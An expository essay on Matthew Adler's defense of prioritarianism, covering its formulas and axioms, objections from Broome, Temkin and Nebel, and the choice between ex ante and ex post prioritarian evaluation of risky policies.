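# Matthew D. Adler's defense of prioritarianism and the choice between ex ante and ex post evaluation of risk

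## What prioritarianism says and how it differs from its rivals

Prioritarianism is a view in moral philosophy and welfare economics about how to compare outcomes that are good for some people and bad for others. It holds that a gain in well-being matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it is. Almost every public policy, whether a new tax, a safety rule or a hospital budget, leaves some people better off and others worse off, so judging whether it is an improvement requires weighing the gains against the losses. Utilitarians add up the gains and subtract the losses, regardless of who receives them. Prioritarians also add and subtract, but they first give extra weight to gains and losses for people who are worse off.

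Matthew D. Adler is a professor of law, economics, philosophy and public policy at Duke University. His Duke Law School faculty page, *Matthew Adler*, lists prioritarianism as his current research agenda. He made his full case for the view in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) and has continued to revise and apply it.

### The two formulas

Take a choice between outcomes in which the same n people exist, and write w₁ for the well-being of the first person, w₂ for that of the second, and so on. The utilitarian score of an outcome is

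w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

and the prioritarian score is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g is a transformation function that turns a person's well-being into moral value. On either view the outcome with the higher score is the better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), which Adler wrote with the philosopher Nils Holtug, puts two conditions on g. It must be strictly increasing, so that extra well-being always counts for something, whoever gets it. And it must be strictly concave, which means that its graph bends over: each further unit of well-being adds less moral value than the unit before. The square root is a simple example. Moving someone from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16 to a sum of square roots, while moving someone from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05.

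This view is distinctive only if the two moves benefit their recipients equally, so w must measure well-being rather than income. An extra thousand dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one, and utilitarians can favor redistribution on that ground alone. Prioritarians add that when two benefits are the same size, as measured by w, the one that goes to the worse-off person matters more.

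Adler applies prioritarianism to lifetime well-being, meaning how good a person's whole life is for that person, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Alex Voorhoeve, in his review *Matthew D. Adler*, explains the reason Adler gives in his 2012 book for using whole lives. A slightly larger gain in one period of a person's life can outweigh a loss in another, making the combination good for that person. A rule that gave priority to bad periods rather than bad lives might count the combination as morally bad, even though it affects nobody else.

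The formulas above presuppose a scale for comparing lives, which is harder to construct. In 2012 Adler built it from rational, informed preferences over whole lives, including other people's, and counted one life as better than another only when all such preferences agreed. Voorhoeve objects that an Epicurean and a Lutheran will agree about little, so many pairs of lives may be incomparable.

### How much priority?

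Nothing so far says how sharply g should bend. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, accordingly treat prioritarianism as a whole family of rules, with one member for each choice of g. In the 2012 book Adler favored a narrower family that takes its name from the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used the formula in 1970 to measure income inequality:

(1/(1 − γ)) × (w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + wₙ^(1−γ))

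The parameter γ (gamma) is a positive number that sets the degree of priority. If it were zero, the formula would become the utilitarian sum. When γ is exactly 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the natural logarithm of w is used instead. If one person has half the well-being of another, a very small gain to the worse-off person counts 2^γ times as much as the same gain to the better-off one. That is about 1.4 times as much when γ is 0.5, twice as much when it is 1, and four times as much when it is 2. As γ grows, the rule approaches leximin, which gives the worst-off person absolute priority over everyone else.

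The example that brought prioritarianism to philosophers' attention shows how much depends on γ. Derek Parfit opened his 1991 Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995), with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy, happy child and another with a painful disability. If the family moves to the city, the second child can get special treatment. If it moves to a suburb, the first child will flourish, and gain much more than the second would gain from the city. Parfit puts the first child at 20 and the second at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb.

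| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| γ = 2 | −0.150 | −0.151 | City |

(For γ = 0.5 the Atkinson formula doubles both scores, which changes nothing in the ranking, so the table leaves the doubling out.)

Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child. A prioritarian can agree, but only with a fairly steep g, because the first child stands to gain five units and the second only one. In the Atkinson family, the verdict switches from suburb to city at a γ of about 1.88. At that value, a small gain to someone with half of another person's well-being counts nearly four times as much as the same gain to the other person. With γ = 2, moving the second child from 9 to 10 adds about 0.011 to the score and dropping the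 first from 25 to 20 subtracts 0.010, so the city is only slightly better.

Little can be read into the margin, since Parfit warned that his figures suggest more precision than well-being has. Whether prioritarianism favors the city also depends on the choice of g, which Parfit thought was a matter of judgment. Adler and Norheim count this flexibility as an advantage, because it lets a policymaker adopt whatever degree of priority seems reasonable. The drawback is that two convinced prioritarians can disagree about Nagel's case.

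### Priority and equality

Nagel described moving to the city as an egalitarian decision, but Parfit's main point in the lecture was that it need not be. Telic egalitarianism is the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, apart from any envy or conflict that results. ("Telic" means that the view is about which outcomes are better, rather than what people owe each other.) Sensible telic egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and they trade this off against equality. Otherwise they would have no reason to prefer everyone flourishing to everyone being equally miserable.

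Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, contains no such trade-off. It holds that benefits to the worse off matter more because those people are at a low absolute level, regardless of how they compare with anyone else. Parfit compared them to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In Nagel's example of the family, someone concerned with the gap between the children has less reason to think that helping the second child would be just as urgent if there were no healthier sibling. Parfit suspected that Nagel would think it just as urgent, and that he was therefore a prioritarian who sometimes used the language of equality.

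The two views can still agree on a verdict. Parfit imagined a divided world, in which two halves of humanity do not know of each other's existence. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. The unequal outcome has the higher average, 150, yet a telic egalitarian may judge it worse because of the inequality. A prioritarian with γ = 2 also judges it worse, but because half the people are at 100 and could have been at 140. With γ = 1, the unequal outcome is narrowly better. The difference between the two views' reasons is clearest when equality is achieved only by making the better off worse off, without benefiting anyone. Such cases are the source of the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism.

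### The axioms

Parfit gave no formula. Adler makes the view exact by stating a few conditions, or axioms, on the ranking of outcomes and asking which rules satisfy all of them.

- Pareto: an outcome that is better for at least one person and worse for nobody is better. If everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who occupies which level. With two people, (20, 10) is exactly as good as (10, 20).
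- Pigou-Dalton: moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, so that the gap between them shrinks and nobody else's well-being changes, is an improvement. So (7, 5, 25, 5) is better than (10, 2, 25, 5).
- Separability: people whose well-being is the same in both outcomes make no difference to the ranking. Suppose that putting two people at 5 each is better than putting them at 10 and 3 when two bystanders are both at 5. It must still be better when the bystanders are at 80 and 30.
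- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after a small enough change in people's well-being.

Utilitarianism satisfies every axiom on the list except Pigou-Dalton, because a pure transfer doesn't change total well-being. Leximin fails Continuity. It ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2), but the ranking reverses if the first person in (1, 3) loses even a tiny amount, however large the second person's advantage.

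Many egalitarian rules violate separability. One well-known type, the generalized Gini rule, multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that depends on rank, with the largest weight for the worst off, and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Able and Baker are at 50 and 100 in one option and at 54 and 90 in the other, while a third person, Rick, is at 70 in both. The scores are 390 and 392, so the more equal option wins. If Rick is instead at 10 in both options, the scores are 230 and 228, and the less equal option wins, even though the possible levels for Able and Baker are the same as before and the choice still makes no difference to Rick.

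If the population is fixed, well-being is measurable, and the ranking is transitive and covers every pair of outcomes, then any rule that satisfies all five axioms is prioritarian. It must rank outcomes by a sum of g(w), for some strictly increasing and strictly concave g. A critic of prioritarianism who accepts this framework has to reject at least one axiom. Adler bases his acceptance of the axioms on an account of the claims that individuals have on a choice between outcomes.

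The result concerns only rankings, though, not the reasons behind them. A further theorem shows that every prioritarian ranking is identical to a ranking by total well-being minus a penalty for inequality, on some measure of inequality. An egalitarian could therefore adopt the prioritarian ranking and still explain it in egalitarian terms.

The axioms also don't single out the Atkinson family. To narrow the choice to that family, Adler added the requirement that multiplying everyone's well-being by the same positive number should never change the ranking. The rationale is that well-being has no natural unit, just as nothing moral could depend on whether a distance is measured in miles or kilometers. But the requirement also needs a meaningful zero, which Adler placed at a life no better and no worse for the person than non-existence. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows that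 the Atkinson formula has problems below that point. For some values of γ, it is undefined when w is negative. For others, such as γ = 3, it ranks a miserable life higher if it becomes more miserable.

Nebel also proves that no prioritarian rule can meet the rescaling requirement once well-being can be either positive or negative. Continuity implies that for some loss v, the outcome (1, −v, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). The rescaling requirement then implies that (2, −2v, 0, 0) is also exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Two Pigou-Dalton transfers, 1 unit from the first person to the third and v units from the fourth to the second, turn this into (1, −v, 1, −v), which must therefore be better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But by Separability and Anonymity, moving the last two people from 0 to 1 and −v should make no difference, so (1, −v, 1, −v) should be exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Nebel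 keeps the prioritarian axioms and drops the rescaling requirement. That looks right, and it means the difficulty counts much more against Adler's favorite formula than against prioritarianism.

### Adding risk

All of this concerns outcomes that a decision-maker can foresee for certain. Real policies have uncertain outcomes, and the standard way to describe them starts with states of the world, which are the ways things might be for all the decision-maker knows. For example, a new drug might work in one state and not in another. Each state has a probability, which expresses how strongly the decision-maker believes it is the actual one. A prospect is a risky option, described by its outcome in each state and that state's probability.

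A person's expected well-being under a prospect is their average well-being across the possible states, weighted by each state's probability. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, illustrates this calculation with rescues. A one-in-two chance of saving eight lives has an expected value of four lives, and a one-in-three chance of saving nine has an expected value of three.

The Bernoulli premise holds that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person higher expected well-being. Suppose Leila's well-being will be 50 for certain under one prospect, and under another has an even chance of being 80 or 20. Her expected well-being is 50 in both, so the premise implies that the two prospects are equally good for her. The premise is common in this literature, and both John Harsanyi and John Broome, whose work supplies the main utilitarian arguments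 against prioritarianism, relied on it.

The premise is not obviously true, and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have both challenged it. The numbers 80, 50 and 20 already measure how good each life would be for Leila, but someone might accept them all and still think that a chance of losing 30 is worse for her than an equal chance of gaining 30 is good.

Even with the premise in place, the prioritarian must decide whether to apply g to a person's expected well-being or to their well-being in each possible outcome, a choice the utilitarian does not face. Suppose g is the square root. Applying it to Leila's expected well-being of 50 gives 7.07 for both the gamble and the certainty. Applying it to the gamble's two outcomes, 80 and 20, and then averaging gives 6.71 for the gamble, though the gamble is no worse for Leila.

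## Adler's argument from individual claims

Pigou-Dalton distinguishes prioritarians from utilitarians, and Separability distinguishes them from most egalitarians. Adler defends both axioms by appealing to fairness. He holds that we should compare two outcomes by considering what each person could say in favor of one over the other. This argument concerns outcomes that are certain, so it does not yet address gambles like Leila's.

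### Claims across outcomes

The idea goes back to Nagel's 1977 Tanner Lecture, in which he orders individual claims by urgency. In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, Adler (2013) takes from Nagel the ideas that people's claims are for improvements in their own well-being and that worse-off people have stronger claims. He leaves aside Nagel's suggestion that claims should be compared only in pairs, regardless of how many people are on each side.

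Voorhoeve sets out the model of the 2012 book in four parts, which apply to any two outcomes x and y:

1. A person who is better off in x than in y has a claim to x over y. Someone equally well off in both has only a null claim, which favors neither.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain.
3. A claim is stronger the lower the level from which the gain starts.
4. If the claims to x, weighted by strength, add up to more than the claims to y, then x is the fairer outcome.

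When only two people have claims and their claims conflict, the person with the stronger claim prevails. In Adler's example, Arthur has a well-being of 8 and Bob 3 in outcome x, while Arthur has 9 and Bob 2 in outcome y. Arthur has a claim to y and Bob has a claim to x, each with one unit at stake. Both outcomes total 11, so utilitarians are indifferent. Adler thinks Bob's claim is surely stronger, just because he is worse off, and so x is better. Going from y to x moves one unit from Arthur to Bob and leaves Arthur better off than Bob, so this verdict is an instance of the Pigou-Dalton principle.

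Pareto follows more easily. If some people are better off in x and nobody is worse off, every claim that isn't null favors x, so x is better. If everyone is equally well off in both outcomes, all claims are null, as they are when an outcome is compared with itself, so the two are equally good. For Anonymity, suppose Arthur and Bob trade places, so that (8, 3) becomes (3, 8). Arthur has a claim to the first outcome and Bob has a claim to the second. The claims are equally strong because each man would rise from 3 to 8, so the outcomes are equally good. A series of such swaps can produce any other rearrangement.

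In a draft paper, *Justice, Claims and Prioritarianism*, Adler (2016) argues that Pareto is a principle of justice, though many people regard it as a principle of efficiency that fairness may have to override. If two outcomes are equally good from every person's standpoint, only an impersonal consideration could favor one of them, and justice, as he understands it, excludes such considerations.

Adler connects this with the separateness of persons, which many philosophers since Rawls have thought distributive justice respects. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* (2025 in print), Adler (2024) distinguishes two things this might mean. The first is that each person's gains and losses should count as a separate factor, so each person has a separate claim. The second is that it should matter whether two changes happen to one person or to two. If April is happier in x but accomplishes less,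 the two changes are combined into a single judgment of how her life goes, and she has one claim. If April is happier but it is Barry who accomplishes less, there are two claims to weigh against each other.

### Why Bob's claim should be stronger

A utilitarian can accept nearly all of this. If the strength of a claim depends only on how much the person stands to gain, Arthur and Bob are still separate people with separate claims, but the claims are equally strong and the resulting ranking is the utilitarian one. So priority for the worse off must come from the third part of the model, not from the separateness of persons in the two senses above.

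In the 2016 draft, Adler defends giving priority to the worse off by imagining what Bob, the worse-off person, could say to Arthur, who is better off. Bob could point out that Arthur is claiming a higher level of well-being than Bob is, and that Arthur will still be no worse off than Bob if Bob gets his way. Surely that has some relevance. Arthur can offer no competing reason, since he would lose exactly what Bob would gain and is no more deserving.

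Adler is more cautious in the 2024 article. When two people at different levels of well-being stand to gain the same amount, he says, their claims may be equally strong, the better-off person's may be stronger, the worse-off person's may be stronger, or the two may be incomparable. He finds it most plausible that the worse-off person's claim is stronger, and offers two intuitions for this. The first is that if either of two equally deserving people could receive the same benefit, the worse-off one should get it, which comes close to restating Pigou-Dalton. The second is more independent of that principle. Comparisons of levels are at least as basic to well-being as comparisons of differences (many economists have accepted the first and rejected the second, and Adler knows of nobody who does the reverse), so it seems arbitrary to make the strength of a claim depend only on differences and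 not use levels even to break ties.

This second intuition, however, supports using distribution only as a tie-breaker. Adler describes a rule called weak utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being and uses distribution only when the totals are equal. It satisfies Pareto, Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton, and it would still have Nagel's family move to the suburb. Continuity rules it out. If (8, 3) is better than (9, 2), then by Continuity it stays better after Arthur and Bob each lose some tiny amount, even though it then has the smaller total. The argument therefore depends heavily on Continuity, which Adler has defended largely on the practical ground that it makes the ranking easier to represent and use.

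The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends Continuity by criticizing rules that violate it, especially leximin. Suppose a pill can either stop Darsh's tension headaches from getting slightly worse or cure many other people of a serious chronic condition. Darsh has the condition too, so he is a little worse off than they are, and leximin gives him the pill however many others there are, which seems absurd. But as the entry notes, some rules violate Continuity without giving anyone absolute priority, and weak utilitarianism is one of them.

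Adler also argues against rival starting points, including the veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose between distributions without knowing which position in them is theirs. If the veil gives Arthur's and Bob's positions equal chances, a chooser who is neutral about risks to well-being would be indifferent between (8, 3) and (9, 2), and even between (5.5, 5.5) and (9, 2). Adler takes this as a reason to reject the veil because he thinks an equal division of the same total is more just, though a committed utilitarian would deny that it is.

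By 2024 Adler conceded that one may plausibly reject the step to Pigou-Dalton and hold that equal gains always ground equal claims. He thinks the best argument for doing so comes from risk, where Pigou-Dalton leads to conflicts with ex ante Pareto.

### Broome's rescaling charge

Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism really differs from utilitarianism. Prioritarians rank outcomes by the sum of g(w). If we define a new measure of well-being, w*, as g(w), then the sum of w* gives the same ranking, and it is a sum of well-being. Prioritarianism therefore looks like utilitarianism with a different scale for well-being.

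Adler's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats, is that w and w* give conflicting measurements of well-being. Let g be the square root. On the original scale, Arthur's gain from 8 to 9 and Bob's gain from 2 to 3 are the same size. On the new scale they are about 0.17 and 0.32, so Bob gains nearly twice as much. Whether he does depends on facts about Arthur's and Bob's lives, so one can't settle it by choosing whichever scale lets a favored moral ranking be written as a sum. The measure of well-being has to be chosen first and be plausible independently of that ranking.

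This works as long as something independent of morality fixes the sizes of gains. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) uses the term "content problem" for the difficulty of saying what fixes them. Some prioritarians treat the quantity of well-being as a primitive notion. Others use von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, a scale that economists construct from preferences between gambles. Greaves argues that these are entirely different theories, and that the intuition that the worse off should have priority does not support the second. Adler is open to this objection because his 2012 measure drew on preferences over lotteries of whole lives. The 2024 article takes no position on what well-being is and assumes that differences in it are comparable. That is enough to answer the charge that the two views are the same, but it leaves open how anyone could tell that Arthur and Bob have equal amounts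 at stake.

### Levelling down

Egalitarians agree with Adler that Bob's lower level matters, but they disagree about why. The levelling-down objection, which Parfit named, targets the telic egalitarian's answer. If Arthur falls from 9 to 2 and Bob stays at 2, the inequality is gone, so on that view the change must be an improvement in one respect, even though Arthur loses a great deal and Bob gains nothing. Egalitarians who also care about total well-being can say that (2, 2) is worse overall, but they must still accept that it is better in one respect, which many people find hard to believe.

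Parfit rejects the egalitarian reply that the inequality was bad for Bob. This reply would imply that, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, Europeans were harmed by the mere existence of better-off people in America and would have benefited if those people had become worse off. Parfit adds that inequality might disappear in a way that made everyone worse off.

On Adler's model, nothing favors levelling down from (9, 2) to (2, 2), because Bob's claim is null and Arthur has a claim to stay at 9. Larry Temkin, the most prominent defender of telic egalitarianism, also works with claims, which he calls complaints, but he bases them on comparisons between people within a single outcome. Bob has a complaint in (9, 2) because he is worse off than Arthur, even if nothing could improve his position. Nobody has a complaint in (2, 2), so for Temkin that outcome is better in one respect.

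According to Voorhoeve, Adler rejects Temkin's model in his book because the model conflicts with Pareto. If Bob's complaint grows as Arthur gets richer, there is no obvious reason why Arthur's gain should always outweigh it. But this doesn't show that egalitarians must violate Pareto, since some ways of weighing total well-being against inequality always satisfy it.

Temkin replies mainly by attacking the principle he thinks lies behind the objection, that one outcome can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect. He calls this principle the Slogan. Suppose a woman can conceive a child now, whose life will be barely worth living, or wait a few months and conceive a different child, who will be happy. Waiting seems clearly better. But if she doesn't wait, the first child isn't worse off for existing, since its life is worth living, and the second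 child never exists to be worse off. On the usual view that existence is neither better nor worse for a person than non-existence, waiting is better for no one, so the Slogan wrongly implies that it can't be better in any respect.

Prioritarians can respond that they never relied on the Slogan. Parfit thought the levelling-down objection had more force than any principle of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares (1, 1, 5, 5) with (3, 7, 10, 15) and raises the question of whether the first is better in any respect, given how much worse off its worst-off people are. One can find the idea that it is better in some respect implausible without a general theory of why.

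Larry Temkin (2000), in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, also uses an argument from Ingmar Persson. If the extra moral weight of helping the badly off is itself an impersonal value, prioritarianism violates the Slogan just as egalitarianism does, and the levelling-down objection is no reason to switch from one to the other. Parfit's version may be open to this argument, but Adler's is less so, because on the claims model the extra weight is the strength of a person's claim, and there is no claim to strengthen unless someone gains. Segall (2015), in *In Defense of Priority (and Equality)*, similarly argues that prioritarians can't use the levelling-down objection because they too sometimes recommend what is better for no one. This argument is strongest under risk, where some prioritarian rules can favor an option that lowers everyone's expected well-being.

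### People whom a choice leaves unaffected

Egalitarians could perhaps accept levelling down if it were the only issue, but separability is a deeper disagreement. In the earlier example, Able can gain 4 units if Baker loses 10. Under the rank-weighted rule, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, whether this change is an improvement depends on how well off Rick is.

| Rick's level | Weighted gain to Able | Weighted loss to Baker | Total score |
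|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Rises from 390 to 392 |
| 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Falls from 230 to 228 |

When Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off and his gain counts triple. If Rick is at 10 instead, Able is only second worst off and his gain counts double, which is no longer enough to favor him. This would be so even if Rick had lived in ancient Egypt. Parfit objected to average utilitarianism on the ground that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether to have children, and it seems no more relevant to a choice between Able and Baker. A government planning a local policy would also need to know how well off people are in other regions and other centuries, which is a practical problem.

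Adler's own argument is that Able's claim should depend on Able's life. If Rick's position makes Able envious or ashamed, that already shows up in Able's well-being, and it is hard to see why it should count again in the strength of his claim. This argument is reasonable, but it puts the burden of proof on the egalitarian and is not itself a proof. Adler called Separability more contestable than Pigou-Dalton in 2013, and the 2024 article does not derive it. That article lists the rank-weighted rule among the rankings that satisfy Pareto, Anonymity and Pigou-Dalton.

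In Temkin's counterexample, space travelers can make a sacrifice to divert an asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from its minerals. In one version the inhabitants are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off. Their absolute level of well-being and the size of the benefit are the same in both. Separability implies that the benefit is worth the same sacrifice in both versions, but Temkin thinks the travelers should be willing to give up more when the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else.

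Prioritarians can say that in the first version it is a pity the asteroid can't go to one of the poorer planets. This explains why the two cases feel different, but it denies Temkin's judgment, which was about how much to sacrifice. Someone who shares that judgment has a reason to reject Separability. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, Priority or What*, therefore concludes that priority is no substitute for equality.

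### One ranking, two justifications

The decomposition theorem shows that any prioritarian ranking can be written as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. An egalitarian who accepts Separability can therefore adopt such a ranking without becoming a prioritarian. One way to calculate the penalty is to find the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution, multiply that level by the number of people, and subtract the result from the actual total.

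With the square root as g, (9, 2) is just as good as giving Arthur and Bob about 4.87 each. That adds up to 9.74, and the penalty is the 1.26 by which this falls short of the actual total of 11. For (8, 3) the penalty is 0.60. Subtracting the penalties ranks (8, 3) higher, as the sum of square roots does, and the same procedure works for every pair of outcomes. It also answers Adler's worry about egalitarians and Pareto, because when someone gains and no one loses, the penalty never grows by as much as the gain.

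The remaining dispute is about reasons. The egalitarian says that (8, 3) is better because it is less unequal, and the prioritarian says that it is better because Bob's claim is stronger. No ranking of outcomes could show which of them is right. But the egalitarian has to explain why this is the right penalty. At (109, 102) the gap is still 7 units, yet the penalty is only about 0.06. An egalitarian can explain that if she thinks of inequality in terms of ratios, but not if she cares about absolute gaps. And an egalitarian who is persuaded by the asteroid case will want a penalty that violates Separability, and the two views will then rank outcomes differently.

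### Desert and new people

In later articles, Adler considers what else the claims model can accommodate. In the 2012 book he set personal responsibility aside for most of the argument, although he thought it important, and the 2013 paper applied Pigou-Dalton only to people who had been equally prudent. Richard Arneson had proposed a prioritarianism that also gives extra weight to the more deserving. Adler (2017), in *Prioritarianism* (2018 in print), concludes that this view is untenable because it conflicts with Pareto.

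The 2024 article has a compact version of the proof. Ingrid and Jim will occupy a high and a low level of well-being, and one of them will be more deserving than the other. Whichever of them is more deserving, it is better if that person has the high level. Who is more deserving also varies between outcomes, as it will if desert depends on how people behave. By Pareto, two outcomes in which Ingrid has the high level and Jim the low one are equally good, even if they differ in who is more deserving. The same is true of two outcomes in which Jim has the high level and Ingrid the low one. It follows that Jim's having the high level is both better and worse than Ingrid's having it.

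One could resist Adler's argument by letting desert affect whether a person has a claim at all, not only how strong it is. Adler replies that the view would then no longer be person-affecting, because it would count something other than gains and losses in well-being. That is true, but largely by definition, and he allows that people who believe in desert can keep that belief by giving up his model.

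The same article extends the model to choices that affect who exists, including Temkin's example of the two children. Adler treats non-existence as equivalent, for the person, to a life at level zero. Both possible children then have claims to exist, and the happy one's is stronger, so waiting is better. Many philosophers think such comparisons are incoherent, because in one of the outcomes nobody exists to be worse off. Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug answer that existing can be better for a person who exists without non-existence being worse for someone who doesn't. Adler finds this persuasive but endorses it only provisionally, and says that without it the attempt to rank outcomes by gains and losses to individuals would have to be abandoned.

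The extension also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Suppose there are 10 people at level 100. Adding 1,990 people at level zero makes the outcome neither better nor worse, because their claims are all null. Sharing the well-being equally, at 0.5 each, is an improvement by Pigou-Dalton, and raising everyone to 1 is a further improvement by Pareto. So 2,000 people at 1 are better than 10 people at 100. Adler accepts this conclusion as a drawback of the view, but his utilitarian opponents face it too. If equal gains always ground equal claims, equal sharing is neutral rather than an improvement, and the other steps still hold.

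## Why Adler applies priority to outcomes and not to expectations

The claims model ranks outcomes, but a policymaker chooses between prospects, usually without knowing who will gain or lose. A vaccine may save thousands of people and kill a few, and nobody knows beforehand who will die. As with Leila's gamble, a prioritarian has to decide where in the calculation to apply g.

### Three rules and a gamble

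Let E[…] stand for an expected value. Ex post prioritarianism scores a prospect by the expected sum of transformed well-being:

E[g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)]

Ex ante prioritarianism works out each person's expected well-being first, and only then transforms and adds:

g(E[w₁]) + g(E[w₂]) + … + g(E[wₙ])

The equally-distributed-equivalent rule comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010). It replaces each outcome with the well-being level w* that would be just as good if everyone had it, so that n × g(w*) = g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), and scores the prospect by E[w*]. Despite the names, all three rules apply at the moment of choice, before anyone knows which state is actual.

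Suppose a gamble gives Carlie 80 and Dave 20 in one of two equally likely states, and the reverse in the other. The alternative gives each of them 46 for certain. With the square root as g, the scores are as follows.

| Rule | Gamble | 46 each for certain | Better prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarianism | 13.42 | 13.56 | 46 for certain |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | 14.14 | 13.56 | Gamble |
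| Equally-distributed-equivalent | 45 | 46 | 46 for certain |

Carlie and Dave each expect 50 from the gamble, and the ex ante rule depends only on these expectations, so it ranks the gamble above 46 each. But in every state the gamble leaves one person at 80 and the other at 20, which a prioritarian with this g thinks worse than 46 each. The ex ante rule therefore violates state dominance. The other two rules satisfy state dominance but violate ex ante Pareto, because they choose 46 each when both people could have expected 50.

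No prioritarian rule can satisfy both state dominance and ex ante Pareto. Whatever g is, Pigou-Dalton makes (50, 50) better than (80, 20), and by Continuity some slightly lower equal level is also better than (80, 20). If g is the square root, any equal level above 45 is high enough. State dominance then implies that giving both people that level for certain is better than the gamble, while ex ante Pareto implies the opposite.

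Two more axioms help distinguish the rules. Expected utility requires scoring each outcome by a number that respects the ranking of outcomes, and ranking prospects by the expectation of that number. Prospect separability extends Separability to risk. If, in each state, a person is equally well off under both prospects, then that person's level of well-being does not affect how the prospects are ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the rules on all four axioms, assuming the Bernoulli premise.

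| Rule | Expected utility | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Prospect separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equally-distributed-equivalent | Yes | Yes | Only if everyone shares the same fate | No |
| Utilitarianism (expected total) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last "no" for Fleurbaey's rule is a real drawback, because the level of someone unaffected by a choice can change which option the rule favors. Suppose Carlie must choose between an even chance of 80 or 20 and a certain 48, and Dave's level is the same either way. If Dave is at 10, the rule favors Carlie's gamble, by 25.6 to 25.5. If he is at 100, it favors her certain 48, by 71.6 to 71.0. A prioritarian who accepted Separability to keep ancient Egyptians from affecting present choices has little reason to let them affect risky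 ones. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) base their axiomatic characterization of ex post prioritarianism on a condition of this kind, which they call prospect independence of the unconcerned.

### Adler and Sanchirico's argument

Adler first defended the ex post approach at length in *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), written with Chris Sanchirico, a scholar of law and economics. They assume welfarism, the view that policy should depend only on people's well-being, and an "equity-regarding" ranking of outcomes, meaning one that satisfies Pigou-Dalton. Both prioritarian and rank-weighted rankings qualify.

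They prove that every continuous ranking of this kind, if applied ex post, must sometimes conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose every possible assignment of people to the levels of an unequal distribution is equally likely, so that everyone expects the average level, k. Giving everyone slightly less than k for certain would remove the inequality in every state. If the reduction is small enough, this option ranks higher ex post, even though it lowers everyone's expectation. The choice between 46 and the gamble is an example with two people.

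Adler and Sanchirico conclude that anyone who cares about equity must give up either welfarism or ex ante Pareto. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because the ex ante approach keeps both, so they also use the sure-thing principle to argue against that approach. Under this principle, if two policies have equally good outcomes in some state, replacing those outcomes with another equally good pair should not change how the policies compare.

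The economist Peter Diamond had offered a well-known counterexample to the sure-thing principle. One policy gives the first person 1 and the second person 0 in both of two equally likely states. Another policy does the same in the first state but reverses the positions in the second. By Anonymity, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so the sure-thing principle implies that the policies are equally good. Diamond preferred the second policy because it gives both people a chance of getting 1. The ex ante rule also ranks the second policy higher. If g is the square root, the second policy scores 1.41 and the first scores 1.

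Adler and Sanchirico reply with an example from Broome in which a fair coin has already come up in the first person's favor. Giving her the prize now corresponds to Diamond's first policy and flipping again to his second, but nobody thinks that two flips are fairer than one. Equal expectations are therefore a poor guide to procedural fairness, which isn't a fact about well-being anyway. This is a good answer to a welfarist, but someone who thinks that fair chances matter in themselves can accept it and conclude that welfarism leaves something out.

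Adler and Sanchirico's more damaging argument is that the ex ante approach is inconsistent over time. A planner flips a coin to decide which of two people will get 100 units of well-being. After seeing the result, she can stop or give up one unit to flip again for the remaining 99, and she has the same choice after every flip. A new flip makes the two people's expectations equal, so an ex ante planner who compares stopping with one more flip keeps flipping. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, she stops only when two units are left, and she does the same if she ranks options by the sum of the square roots of the two expectations. Each person could have had an expectation of 50 from a single flip, but ends up with an expectation of 1. A planner who foresaw her own later choices would waste less, but if she used the square root and stopped at ties, she would still flip until 64 units remained.

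The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes a related objection in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (2022). He shows that the ex ante rule can prescribe a series of choices that together lower everyone's expected well-being. The rule's main attraction is that it respects people's expectations, but it guarantees this only for choices taken one at a time.

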